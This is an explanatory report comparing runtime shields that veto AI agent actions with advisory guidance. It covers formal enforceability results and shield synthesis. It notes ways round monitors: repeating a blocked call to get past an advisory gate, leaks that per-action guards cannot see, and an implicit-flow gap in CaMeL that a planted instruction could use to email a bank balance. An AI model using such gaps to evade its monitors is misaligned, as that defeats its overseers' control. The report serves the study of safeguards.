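# Vetoes and suggestions for safe agents: runtime shields, synthesized guidance, and whether guidance can replace the shield for language model agents

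## Two ways to keep an agent within the rules

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions, such as a controller steering a delivery drone or a language model that sends messages and books flights. Developers who want an agent to follow certain rules while it runs can veto an action it proposes, which means refusing to execute it, or they can offer guidance, which points the agent to a compliant next step by giving it information or shifting the probabilities of its actions. A shield is a runtime component, built from a formal statement of the rules, that keeps the agent's executed actions within them. Shields have mostly worked by blocking or replacing actions. Some newer systems compute guidance from the same rules, which raises the question of whether guidance could replace the veto.

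Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, illustrate the contrast with an office example. Emily sends her assistant David the time of a meeting and her ID number. Mike, who works under Emily, then asks David for both. Mike should get the time but not her ID number. The language model agent that handles David's messages drafts a reply containing both.

Suppose David's agent runs under a veto. A guard model, a separate language model that allows or blocks what the agent proposes, blocks the draft. The block covers the whole message, so the ID number stays private, but Mike still doesn't know when the meeting is. The agent gets back only an error message about privacy violations. A capable agent may guess that the ID number was the problem and send only the time. It may also give up, or try nearly the same message again.

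With guidance, the extra model works earlier. An instructor model processes Mike's request as it comes in and writes the agent a note: give the time, decline the number. An agent that follows the note sends Mike exactly what he should have. But nothing holds the agent to it. The note is just more text in the agent's input, and if Mike fakes an emergency the agent may send the number anyway. (In Wen and colleagues' simulations the instructor beat the guard on both privacy and helpfulness against ordinary requesters, though strategic attackers weakened the privacy protection of both.)

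### The agent loop

The agent observes its situation, chooses an action, acts, observes the result, and repeats the cycle. The guard and the instructor interrupt this cycle at different points.

Much of the work on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to run this cycle by trial and error. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, a probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward for each such transition. A policy is a rule for picking actions from states. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return $R=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the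 example of a drone that must deliver a package across a gridded city. From one cell near a building, flying north works with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind pushes the drone into the building. The drone learns about such risks by trying actions. Developers can penalize crashes, and the drone will then tend to crash less, but the penalty gives no guarantee of safety during training or afterwards, and shields are meant to provide one.

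A language model agent runs the same loop through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the version in OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until a final message comes out. Wen and colleagues write the choice of action as

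$$a_{t+1} = \mathcal{LM}_A(\mathcal{C}_{\le t}),$$

where $\mathcal{LM}_A$ is the agent's language model and the context $\mathcal{C}_{\le t}$ holds the system prompt, the user's messages and every earlier action paired with its result. So the "state" here is a growing pile of text. The actions are text too, and their arguments can be any string at all, which makes it much harder to list the safe ones than it is for a drone with four directions.

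The loop is well suited to a veto because the model only requests actions, and other code carries them out. *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The other code can block a request whatever arguments the model's output contains, unless the component that decides is itself a model that can be persuaded.

A veto therefore binds only where its owner controls execution. When a developer's own application runs the tool, the application can refuse. Tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, have usually finished by the time the application sees a record of the call, so a veto from the application would come too late. Bolin mentions a similar gap in Codex, where the sandbox covers the built-in shell tool but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Conversation with a person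 may not pass through a tool at all. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) present a shield for tool-calling agents but concede that it cannot ensure that what the agent says in natural language is correct. David's agent is an easy case because it replies to Mike by calling a messaging tool.

### Rules, pre-shields and post-shields

A specification is the rules written in a form that a program can check. Formally, it defines a set of allowed traces, where a trace is the full record, in order, of what the agent observed and did.

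The rules discussed in this report are of two kinds, safety properties and obligations. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the exact condition that every forbidden trace has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation could be allowed. Any breach therefore shows up at a definite step. For example, "Mike never receives the ID number" is a safety property that fails at the step that sends the number. An obligation, called a liveness property in the formal literature, requires that something happen eventually, such as "Mike gets an answer". Without a deadline, no finite record can prove a breach, since the answer might still be on its way.

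An agent that does nothing satisfies the first rule but fails the second. Omissions are also a practical problem. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) looks at coding agents that leave out required safety steps, such as enforcing the expiry of a login cookie. A veto can't catch these failures because there is no bad action to block.

A shield also has to look ahead. A car a metre from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but if it is moving fast it can't stop in time, so checking only the present state isn't enough. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) represents this foresight as a function $\xi$ that takes the history so far, $h$, and gives the set $\xi(h)$ of actions the agent may take next and still be sure of staying safe. Computing $\xi$ is the hard part of building a shield. Once it exists, a developer can use it in either of two places.

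A pre-shield gives the agent the set $\xi(h)$ and the agent picks from it. A post-shield lets the agent pick first and then checks the action $a$:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in \xi(h),\\ \text{some } u \in \xi(h) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced both placements for reinforcement learning, calling them preemptive and post-posed shielding. The overview article lists practical reasons to prefer one or the other. A pre-shield lets the learner choose among the safe actions, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with almost any learning algorithm, but it can disrupt learning because the learner proposes one action and receives the reward for another. Developers can avoid this by crediting the reward to the action that was executed. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive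 Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that correcting an action after it is proposed often takes less computation, because the shield has to find only one safe action instead of all of them.

The second line of the formula replaces the bad action. A drone's shield needs a substitute action because a drone in flight is always doing something. A guard on a language model agent usually just executes nothing and returns a message, since an action like messaging Mike can wait.

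Here, "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" refer only to whether the shield acts before or after the agent picks an action. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, instead use "pre-shielding" for shields that act while a policy is being trained and "post-shielding" for shields that act at deployment. By their definition, both placements above could count as post-shielding.

### Timing and authority

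Pre-shields and post-shields differ in when they act. The guard and the instructor in Emily's case differ both in when they act and in whether the agent can ignore them. A safeguard is binding if the agent cannot act against it, and advisory otherwise. When a safeguard acts and whether it is binding are separate choices, and all four combinations exist.

| | Binding | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Early: before the agent proposes an action | Pre-shield: the drone chooses from a list of moves that cannot lead to a crash | Written advice: the instructor's note to share the time and decline the number |
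| Late: after the agent proposes an action | Post-shield: the drone's unsafe move gives way to a safe one | Warning: the agent sees a prediction that its action will break a rule, and may go ahead |

The bottom right cell is the least familiar. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a safeguard of this kind. The agent proposes an action, a second model predicts the consequences, and the agent is then free to keep or revise the action.

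Replacing a veto with guidance can therefore mean changing the timing, the authority, or both. Swapping the guard model for an instructor in David's inbox changes both, and it also changes the content of the message, because only the instructor suggests an alternative. If the instructor then does better, we can't tell from that comparison alone which difference caused the improvement. A veto can also include guidance. MENTOR's veto is late and binding, but when it blocks a booking, it also gives the agent the rule the agent broke and a suggested call that would comply.

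Cleaner comparisons change either timing or authority, but not both. A pre-shield and a post-shield built on the same $\xi$ differ only in timing, and both are binding. To compare levels of authority, Zhao and colleagues ran a second version of their safeguard, in which a gate uses the same kind of prediction to block actions and send them back to the agent for revision. On digital office workflows, all four models they tested followed the rules better with the gate than with the warning. Results on simulated household tasks were mixed.

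*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) isolates the effect of authority even more tightly, using language model agents that approve sets of limits on an electricity distribution grid. The agents had a checking tool that issued a token for each set it accepted. In one mode the grid executed whatever the agent submitted, and in the other it executed only approvals with a matching token. The prompts differed by a single sentence. Making the check mandatory did not reduce violations. When the check was optional, the smaller model, Haiku, already called it in 93% of episodes, and the larger, Sonnet, called it in all of them. Nearly all the remaining violations came from approvals the checker had passed. A mandatory check only makes a difference when the agent would otherwise have skipped or overruled a correct check, and these agents rarely did.

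A system can also fall between binding and advisory. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) inserts a guidance message before a customer-service agent responds to each user turn. It also has a gate that blocks the first unauthorised attempt to change a customer's records, then switches off until the user's next turn. Kang and colleagues call this mode advisory, which seems right, since the agent can get the call through by immediately repeating it.

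For language models, the early, binding cell is hard to fill. If developers have access to the probabilities the model assigns to its next token (roughly, the next word fragment), they can set to zero those that would complete a forbidden call, and one version of MENTOR does this. Many commercial models don't expose what this requires. A developer can still leave a tool off the list the model receives, but this also blocks the tool's legitimate uses. Removing the messaging tool would protect Emily's ID number, but it would also keep the meeting time from Mike. In practice, moving a safeguard earlier for such a model often means replacing it with advice, so the safeguard is no longer binding even though no one has argued for that change.

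### Where the idea came from

Shielding grew out of runtime monitoring, in which software tracks what a program does as it runs, and supervisory control, a branch of engineering theory in which a high-level controller disables some of the actions open to a lower-level one. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes three early methods for enforcing rules on a monitored program. Schneider's method halted the program at a violation, that of Ligatti and colleagues suppressed or inserted actions, and that of Falcone and colleagues held actions in a buffer until they proved safe.

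These methods did not work for hardware circuits, which must produce an output at every tick with no delay. For such circuits, Bloem and colleagues introduced the shield in 2015, an automatically constructed component that corrects wrong outputs immediately and otherwise leaves the design alone. Their example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. Sensors, pedestrian buttons and timing tricks may make the controller too complicated to verify, but only three rules really matter: never show green to both roads, show red to both when an emergency vehicle approaches, and pass through red on both before the green changes sides. A small shield can enforce these rules whatever the controller does.

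Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents in a paper posted in August 2017, though the overview article dates the first work on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018. For years afterwards, shields for already trained policies dealt mainly with safety properties. In 2025, Anand and colleagues extended them to obligations by raising the probability of actions that make progress instead of only removing bad ones. Shields and rule-based guards for language model agents became more common at about the same time, and MENTOR applied Anand and colleagues' technique to tool calls in October 2026.

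## Sorting the requirements: what a veto can and cannot enforce

Before building a safeguard, a developer has to work out which rules a veto could enforce. That depends on the form of the rule, and hardly at all on how much the rule matters. Suppose the agent that answers David's messages also books his travel, under five rules:

1. Don't book business class without approval.
2. Check the distance of a trip before booking it.
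3. Make the booking eventually.
4. Tell Mike the meeting time but not Emily's ID number.
5. Don't let a reply depend on confidential information at all.

### Monitors that can only halt

The basic result comes from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which considered monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

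The proof rests on what the monitor knows. It sees one run, so its verdict on that run can't depend on what the program would have done in other circumstances. It also doesn't know the future. Write $\hat P(\tau)$ for "the run so far, $\tau$, obeys the rule", and suppose $\tau$ breaks the rule but some continuation would put things right. The program might stop at $\tau$, so the monitor has to reject it at once, and every continuation is lost with it:

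$$\neg\hat P(\tau)\;\Rightarrow\;\neg\hat P(\tau\sigma)\quad\text{for every continuation }\sigma.$$

Finally, a monitor that rejects a run must do so after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

The converse fails, because the monitor also needs the power to stop whatever breaks the rule. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. A breach occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent it because it can't stop time from passing. If the limit counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program, though the person waiting still doesn't get the resource.

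Schneider also considered a monitor that, instead of terminating the program at a bad step, notifies it so that the program can try another. Having this option doesn't let the monitor enforce any more rules. A monitor that always had to notify instead of terminating could enforce fewer, because under some rules a program can reach a point where no next step is acceptable. So an explanation attached to a veto may help the agent finish its task, but it doesn't change which rules the veto can enforce.

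### Monitors that edit

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that a monitor with more ways to intervene can enforce more policies. Their edit automata can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one of their own. An edit automaton's output must always obey the policy, and a run that already obeys the policy must come out unchanged.

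The extra power comes from withholding actions. The monitor holds back the program's actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect, then releases them once the run has become acceptable. This can enforce every rule that Ligatti and colleagues call a renewal property, provided that an algorithm can check whether a finite run satisfies the rule and that the rule allows doing nothing. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its opening stretches do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some obligations.

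In one of their examples, the rule is that a program that takes any action must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back every action until the program requests the audit, then releases them all. If the program never requests the audit, the monitor enforces the rule only by letting none of the program's actions take effect.

Other obligations fall outside the class. For example, an agent that must answer every request may eventually answer each one but always have at least one outstanding. A monitor that waits until no requests are outstanding would never release anything.

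Withholding is also a poor fit for an office agent. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. David's agent may have to ask him which flight he prefers before it can book one, so the monitor can't hold that message back until the booking exists. The monitor also can't insert some actions, for instance because it lacks a secret key they require.

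### The five rules

| Rule | Kind | Veto | Inserted or edited action | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before business class | Safety property | Block the booking until an approval is on record | Send the approval request | "Ask for approval first" |
| Distance check before booking | Safety property | Block the booking until the check is on record | Run the check | "Check the distance first" |
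| Booking eventually made | Obligation | Block only the attempt to finish without it | Make the booking, if the monitor knows which flight | "You still have to book" |
| Meeting time but not ID number | Obligation and safety property | Block messages that contain the number | Remove the number and send the rest | "Give the time, decline the number" |
| No dependence on confidential information | Hyperproperty (explained below) | Block every reply once the agent has read the information | Send a fixed reply, the same whatever the information is | "Ignore why David is busy" |

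The suggestions in the last column enforce nothing by themselves, because their effect depends on the agent. They can make a bad run less likely but not impossible.

The approval rule is the easiest for a veto to enforce. The monitor records approvals and refuses any business-class booking that lacks one. It must match each approval to a particular booking, or a single approval would permit every later trip. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies rules of this form to customer-service agents. For example, an agent may look up an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if that customer owns the order. Checking every tool call against such rules raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rate from 77.4% to 100% and its task completion rate from 71.8% to 75.2%.

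A veto can enforce the distance rule, even though the rule looks like an obligation because it demands an action. The check is required only before a booking, so any breach shows up at the booking, where the monitor can block it. The monitor could also run the check itself just before releasing the booking. That would satisfy the letter of the rule, but the agent would have picked the flight without knowing the distance. Blocking the booking and telling the agent to check first is slower, but the agent then learns the distance while it can still use it to choose a flight.

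Developers can handle many omissions the same way, by picking an action the agent is likely to attempt later and blocking it until the missing step is done. The most general choice is finishing the task. The program that runs a language model agent can treat the agent's final message as an action and refuse it until a booking is on record. "Make the booking eventually" then becomes "don't finish without a booking", which is a safety property. This works for any obligation whose completion a program can check.

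A veto still can't make the agent do the work. Schneider describes a rule under which a seller who has taken a customer's payment may do nothing except deliver the service. The seller can obey it by doing nothing. David's agent can likewise search for flights over and over, or keep trying to finish, until it runs out of steps without booking. Because the flight may be full, a sensible developer will let the agent finish by reporting failure or handing the task to a person, but the agent can then do either even when a booking is possible.

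The rule about the meeting time has two parts. A veto can keep the ID number from Mike, but the agent or the monitor has to act to get the time to him. Checking each message separately isn't enough to protect the number, since an agent could send half the digits today and half tomorrow. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case with a calendar task in which each disclosure was allowed on its own but the total had a limit. An agent running on the model Qwen3-30B went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs without a guard, and in 20 of 60 with a guard that screened each action separately against the stated purpose. A guard that kept a running total brought this to zero and blocked nothing in 120 control runs. A second agent, running on Gemma-4, never went over the limit, even without a guard.

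### A rule that compares possible runs

The rule against depending on confidential information is harder to enforce, and keeping a longer record doesn't help. Pandey and colleagues use the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell coworkers when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the assistant offers a coworker slot 10 when one of the user's busy slots is an ordinary meeting, but slot 11 when that busy slot is a confidential interview and everything else is the same. Both slots are free in both cases and neither reply mentions an interview, so each reply is fine on its own. But a coworker who knows the assistant's habits could infer the interview from the offer.

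*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave such rules their name. An ordinary property is a set of allowed runs, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so it allows or forbids whole systems. A limit on the average response time across all runs is a hyperproperty, because whether a delay in one run is acceptable depends on the delays in the others. Noninterference, the requirement that the actions of people with high clearance don't affect what people with low clearance observe, is also a hyperproperty. To judge one run, you need to know whether the system could also produce a run that lacks the high-clearance commands but looks the same to people with low clearance.

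Pandey and colleagues write the assistant's rule as a condition on every pair of runs $t$ and $t'$ that the system can produce:

$$\mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t')\;\wedge\;D(\mathrm{hi}(t))=D(\mathrm{hi}(t'))\;\Rightarrow\;\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t))=\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t')).$$

Here $\mathrm{low}$ is the public input, $\mathrm{hi}$ is the sensitive context, and $D$ picks out the part of that context that the agent may use, such as which slots are free. $\mathrm{obs}$ is the disclosure, and $\alpha$ keeps the features of it that matter to the rule, such as which slots the agent offers. If two runs agree on everything the agent may use, they must also agree on these features of the disclosure.

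Under this definition, no single run can break the rule, because any run satisfies the condition when compared with itself. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag anything. This is true however capable the monitor is, even if it is a frontier language model.

Pandey and colleagues illustrated this with nine language models as judges, in 30 trials each. When the judges saw one action at a time, eight never blocked a step of the leaking pair. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in 3 of 30 trials, about as often as it blocked a harmless control. When the judges saw both runs together, eight caught the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17 of 30 trials. The test favoured the comparison, though, because the researchers supplied a matched pair built to show a leak, whereas in an office somebody would have to produce the second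 run.

Language models often give different answers to the same input, so two replies may differ even when no secret has influenced either. The sensible requirement is then that the distribution of replies doesn't depend on the secret, but no finite number of samples can establish that with certainty. When Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task, they at first found a significant leak. Their analysis had counted a word that happened to differ between the two conditions, although the slots offered were identical. After correcting this, they found no leaks in 80 episodes, which puts the leak rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence.

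A veto can still enforce a stricter rule that implies this one. One of Schneider's examples is a monitor that forbids sending any message after the program has read a file. No message can then leak the file's secrets, but an assistant under this rule could never answer anyone after reading David's calendar. A less drastic option is to keep the secret away from whatever writes the reply. If the model that drafts the offer receives only the free and busy times, its reply can't depend on the interview. According to Pandey and colleagues, this takes one extra run and loses whatever use the hidden context would have had. This safeguard is binding and acts early, but it restricts what the agent knows rather than what it does.

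### Enforcing hyperproperties at runtime

*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the specification languages and algorithms that researchers have since developed for hyperproperties. To enforce hyperproperties, researchers either overcome the single-run limit by giving the monitor more than one run or accept some false alarms.

In *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022), Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues correct a system's outputs instead of halting it, partly because an attacker may learn something from the halt. A guard that blocks David's replies only when a secret is involved can leak information in the same way.

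Their method works when a fixed number of runs proceed side by side. The enforcer computes in advance which joint histories still leave a way to satisfy the rule, and takes over when the system is about to leave them. They tested it on a protocol that should treat two competing processes symmetrically. The advance computation took 313 seconds for pairs of runs and didn't finish within two hours for more than two. Once prepared, the enforcer handled pairs of 10,000-step runs in about 0.15 seconds on average, even though it had to intervene in every pair.

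An office agent's case is harder because its conversations come one after another with no fixed limit. Coenen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a rule is enforceable across successive sessions. They also give a method that keeps the current session consistent with all earlier ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the next session will have a solution. For David's agent, this could mean offering the same slot whenever the same request meets the same free times. But free-text requests seldom repeat exactly, so the method would need a way to decide which ones count as the same.

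Another approach is to construct the missing run. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, consider the rule that every run must look, from outside, like some run that started without a secret. A monitor that only observes can never report a breach, because a matching run might still appear later. They therefore supply a function that generates a set of runs containing at least every run that starts without a secret. If none of these matches, the monitor can report a breach. This method is hard to apply to a language model agent because nobody has an exact description of what the model would have written without the secret. *PACE* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing limits on agents' tool calls, raises a similar problem and uses noninterference as a standard for comparison, without claiming to achieve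 it.

The strongest guarantee so far for language model agents comes from tracking where information goes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, built a small programming language in which every value carries a label such as "secret" or "untrusted", and every computation passes the labels on. Tools can check the labels before they act. A conversation with the model takes on the labels of all the messages sent in it, so secrets need a separate conversation to keep their label off later replies. Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, satisfies a form of noninterference. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

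Such tracking is easy to get wrong, and Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL, an earlier defence. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then sets it to false in a branch that runs only when the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the branch never runs, so a monitor that labels only the effects of code that runs leaves the variable public. The program can then email an attacker whenever "rich" is true, revealing that the balance is high. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, Garby and colleagues' agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, which halve CaMeL's score when turned on.

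### Missing facts and unwritten rules

A monitor cannot enforce even a simple safety property if it lacks the facts the property depends on. If David's manager approves a business-class ticket in the corridor, the monitor has no record of the approval and will block a legitimate booking. Sometimes the monitor can look up the missing fact. Kamath and colleagues enforce a rule that refunds go to the original payment method or a gift card. The agent's tool calls may never have revealed the original method, so their checker looks it up in the store's records. The monitor also has to recognise every relevant action. As Schneider notes, a ban on sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send one.

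Pandey and colleagues compared six published safeguards by how much each could observe, judging from the designs without running the code. Having a person approve each tool call while seeing only that call covered none of the eight kinds of violation considered. The two designs with the fullest view covered seven, though one of them would also raise some false alarms. None of the six covered hidden dependence on a secret, because none compares runs.

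A veto built from a specification also can't enforce a rule that the specification leaves out. Writing the rules takes judgment, most of all for the rule about confidential information, because somebody has to decide which context a reply may depend on and which differences between replies matter. Other rules don't occur to anyone in advance. For example, the company may have a rule about ID numbers but none about telling Mike that Emily is on medical leave. A guard model might still block that message, and an instructor model might advise against it, since both can draw on general ideas about privacy. Emily's privacy then depends on a language model's judgment, and with the instructor it also depends on whether David's agent follows the advice.

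## Building a shield that vetoes unsafe actions

For a rule that a program can check, building a shield means computing $\xi$, the function that gives the safe actions at each step. Alshiekh and colleagues showed how to compute it from the safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The heavy computation happens before the agent starts, so the shield only has to look up the safe actions at runtime.

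### From a rule to a game

Their running example is a hot water tank. A learning agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds after every switch to limit wear.

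The developer first writes these rules in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step":

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{level}>0)\;\wedge\;\mathsf{G}(\mathit{level}<100)\;\wedge\;\mathsf{G}\big((\mathit{open}\wedge\mathsf{X}\,\mathit{close})\rightarrow \mathsf{XX}\,\mathit{close}\wedge\mathsf{XXX}\,\mathit{close}\big)$$

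Under the last part, if a valve closes at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. A matching clause, left out here, applies when a valve opens.

A standard algorithm then turns the formula into a safety automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads each observation and action. A trace obeys the rule if the automaton never leaves its safe states. The automaton serves as the shield's memory. For the tank, it has to record how many seconds have passed since the last switch, while a rule such as "never enter this cell" needs no memory.

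Next, the developer supplies an abstraction of the environment, which is a second automaton. For the tank, it tracks the water level in whole litres and lists which levels can follow which. It leaves out how likely each change is and how much energy the heater uses, but it must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real tank can do.

Combining the two automata gives a safety game, in which each state pairs a state of the rule with a state of the environment. The tank's game has 602 states. In every round the environment picks an observation and the agent picks an action, and the agent wins if play never leaves the safe states. Treating the environment as an opponent means preparing for every outcome that the abstraction allows.

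Solving the game yields the winning region $W$, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield then allows an action exactly when it leads to a state in $W$:

$$\xi(g,l)=\{a \mid \delta(g,l,a)\in W\}$$

Here $g$ is the current state of the game, which stands in for the whole history, $l$ is the latest observation, and $\delta$ gives the next state. For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow could add 6 litres. When the water runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which users could draw off 3 litres. The rules don't include either threshold, and the developer didn't have to work them out.

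### Computing the winning region

The computation starts from the set $F$ of all states that are not yet in violation. It repeatedly removes every state where each available action would let the environment leave the current set:

$$W_0=F,\qquad W_{i+1}=\{s\in W_i \mid \text{some action in } s \text{ has all its possible outcomes in } W_i\}.$$

When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is $W$. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same computation as growing a set of dangerous states backwards from the unsafe ones. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

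As an example, an agent moves along a row of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It can step left or right, but stepping left from cell 0 leaves it in place. Cell 4 is a cliff. Cell 3 is icy, and any action there may slide the agent into cell 4.

| Round | Set at the start | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0, 1, 2, 3} | 3 | Both actions may slide the agent off the cliff |
| 2 | {0, 1, 2} | Nothing | Every cell still has a step left that stays in the set |

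The winning region is {0, 1, 2}. In cell 2, a step right would leave this region, so the shield blocks "right" there and allows everything else. The block comes one step before any harm could happen. A simpler check that only tested whether the next cell was the cliff would let the agent onto the ice, where it has no safe action left. If cell 2 were also icy and could slide the agent into cell 3, the computation would run one more round and the block would move back to cell 1.

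An agent that stepped onto cell 3 might well get back unharmed, but the shield blocks the step because it can't rule out a slide. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields block an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, taking it creates a risk of violation that no later choice can remove. So if such a shield blocks too much, the developer should look for the cause in the abstraction or the rule.

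### Masking, replacement and projection

The same winning region can support a pre-shield or a post-shield, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a formal construction of both.

Jin and colleagues distinguish three ways to impose the result on a learning agent. Masking is pre-shielding, while replacement and projection are both forms of post-shielding. Replacement swaps an unsafe proposal for some safe action, such as a fixed "stop" or a random safe move. Projection swaps it for the closest safe action. This makes more sense for a steering angle, where a slightly different angle has a similar effect, than for a choice between "send" and "delete". Jin and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark in which replacement performed best. Replacement is also often the easiest of the three to implement.

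| | Masking | Replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner gets | Only the safe actions | All actions, but some proposals lead to the effects of another action | All actions, but some proposals lead to the effects of a similar action |
| Penalty for unsafe choices | None, because the learner can't make them | Optional | Optional |
| Is the policy safe without the shield? | No guarantee | No guarantee, even with a penalty | No guarantee, even with a penalty |

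With the optional penalty, the learner can find out that a proposed action is unsafe without the action being executed. Without the penalty, the learner may come to prefer an unsafe action, because proposing it leads to a safe and possibly rewarding result. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this preference does no harm while the shield is running, but it means the shield can never be removed. The shield has to stay even with the penalty, because nothing ensures that the final policy avoids every unsafe action.

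One of their experiments suggests that penalties can also make the agent worse at its task. A robot in a 15-by-9 grid had to visit two regions in order while another robot circled the centre. The learner proposed either one action or a ranked list of three, from which the shield executed the first safe one. Each version was tested with and without penalties for unsafe proposals. Only the learner that proposed three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

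### What happens when the shield comes off

A learner under a mask never experiences the results of the actions the mask blocks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), Carr, Jansen and colleagues tested how this affects an agent that later loses its shield. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes on each of six grid tasks, such as reaching an exit without running into a moving robot. Some agents had no shield, some kept theirs throughout, and others had a shield for the first 1,000 episodes and then lost it, either all at once or gradually. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield was active fell from 1 to 0, so the agents occasionally took an unsafe action and received the negative reward.

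| Shield | Episodes with a violation, during training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

The figures are averages over the six tasks, for a learning algorithm called REINFORCE. After training, agents that had lost the shield all at once broke the rules about half as often as agents that never had one, so they did learn something under the veto. Phasing the shield out reduced violations far more, but not to zero, so the shield has to stay where a breach is unacceptable. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is too strict and an occasional breach would be unfortunate but not dangerous.

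### Effects on learning

Alshiekh and colleagues' original experiments were small. Computing each shield took about two seconds or less. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and didn't change how well the agent learned to play.

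*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python library that computes shields and connects them to standard learning software. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The adversary followed a fixed patrol route, but the shield assumed that it could move in the worst possible way. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal while persistently avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to evade it and kept collecting low rewards. Pranger and Könighofer explain that the shielded agent only had to learn the task because the shield handled avoidance.

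A shield speeds up learning only if unsafe actions are a large part of what makes the task hard. In experiments by Carr and colleagues, an agent acting at random in a maze with traps crashed after about 12 steps on average, while the same agent with a shield reached the goal after about 47. In a pursuit task, the shield made little difference to the reward because it rarely restricted the agent, and the collisions it did prevent were unlikely anyway.

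### What the guarantee covers

A shield built from a safety game guarantees that no run will break the specification if the agent starts in the winning region and the real environment never does anything the abstraction rules out. This guarantee holds during and after training, whatever the learning algorithm.

If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the guarantee no longer holds. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts such a run as a win for the agent. This is reasonable, since no shield could prepare for everything, but it means the proof offers no protection if the model is wrong.

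The shield also has to identify the current state correctly. If a faulty sensor reports cell 1 when the agent is in cell 2, the shield will allow the step onto the ice. In Pranger and Könighofer's library, the developer often has to write the function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model, and a mistake there has the same effect. The overview article gives the example of a shield that can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that the vision system recognises an obstacle.

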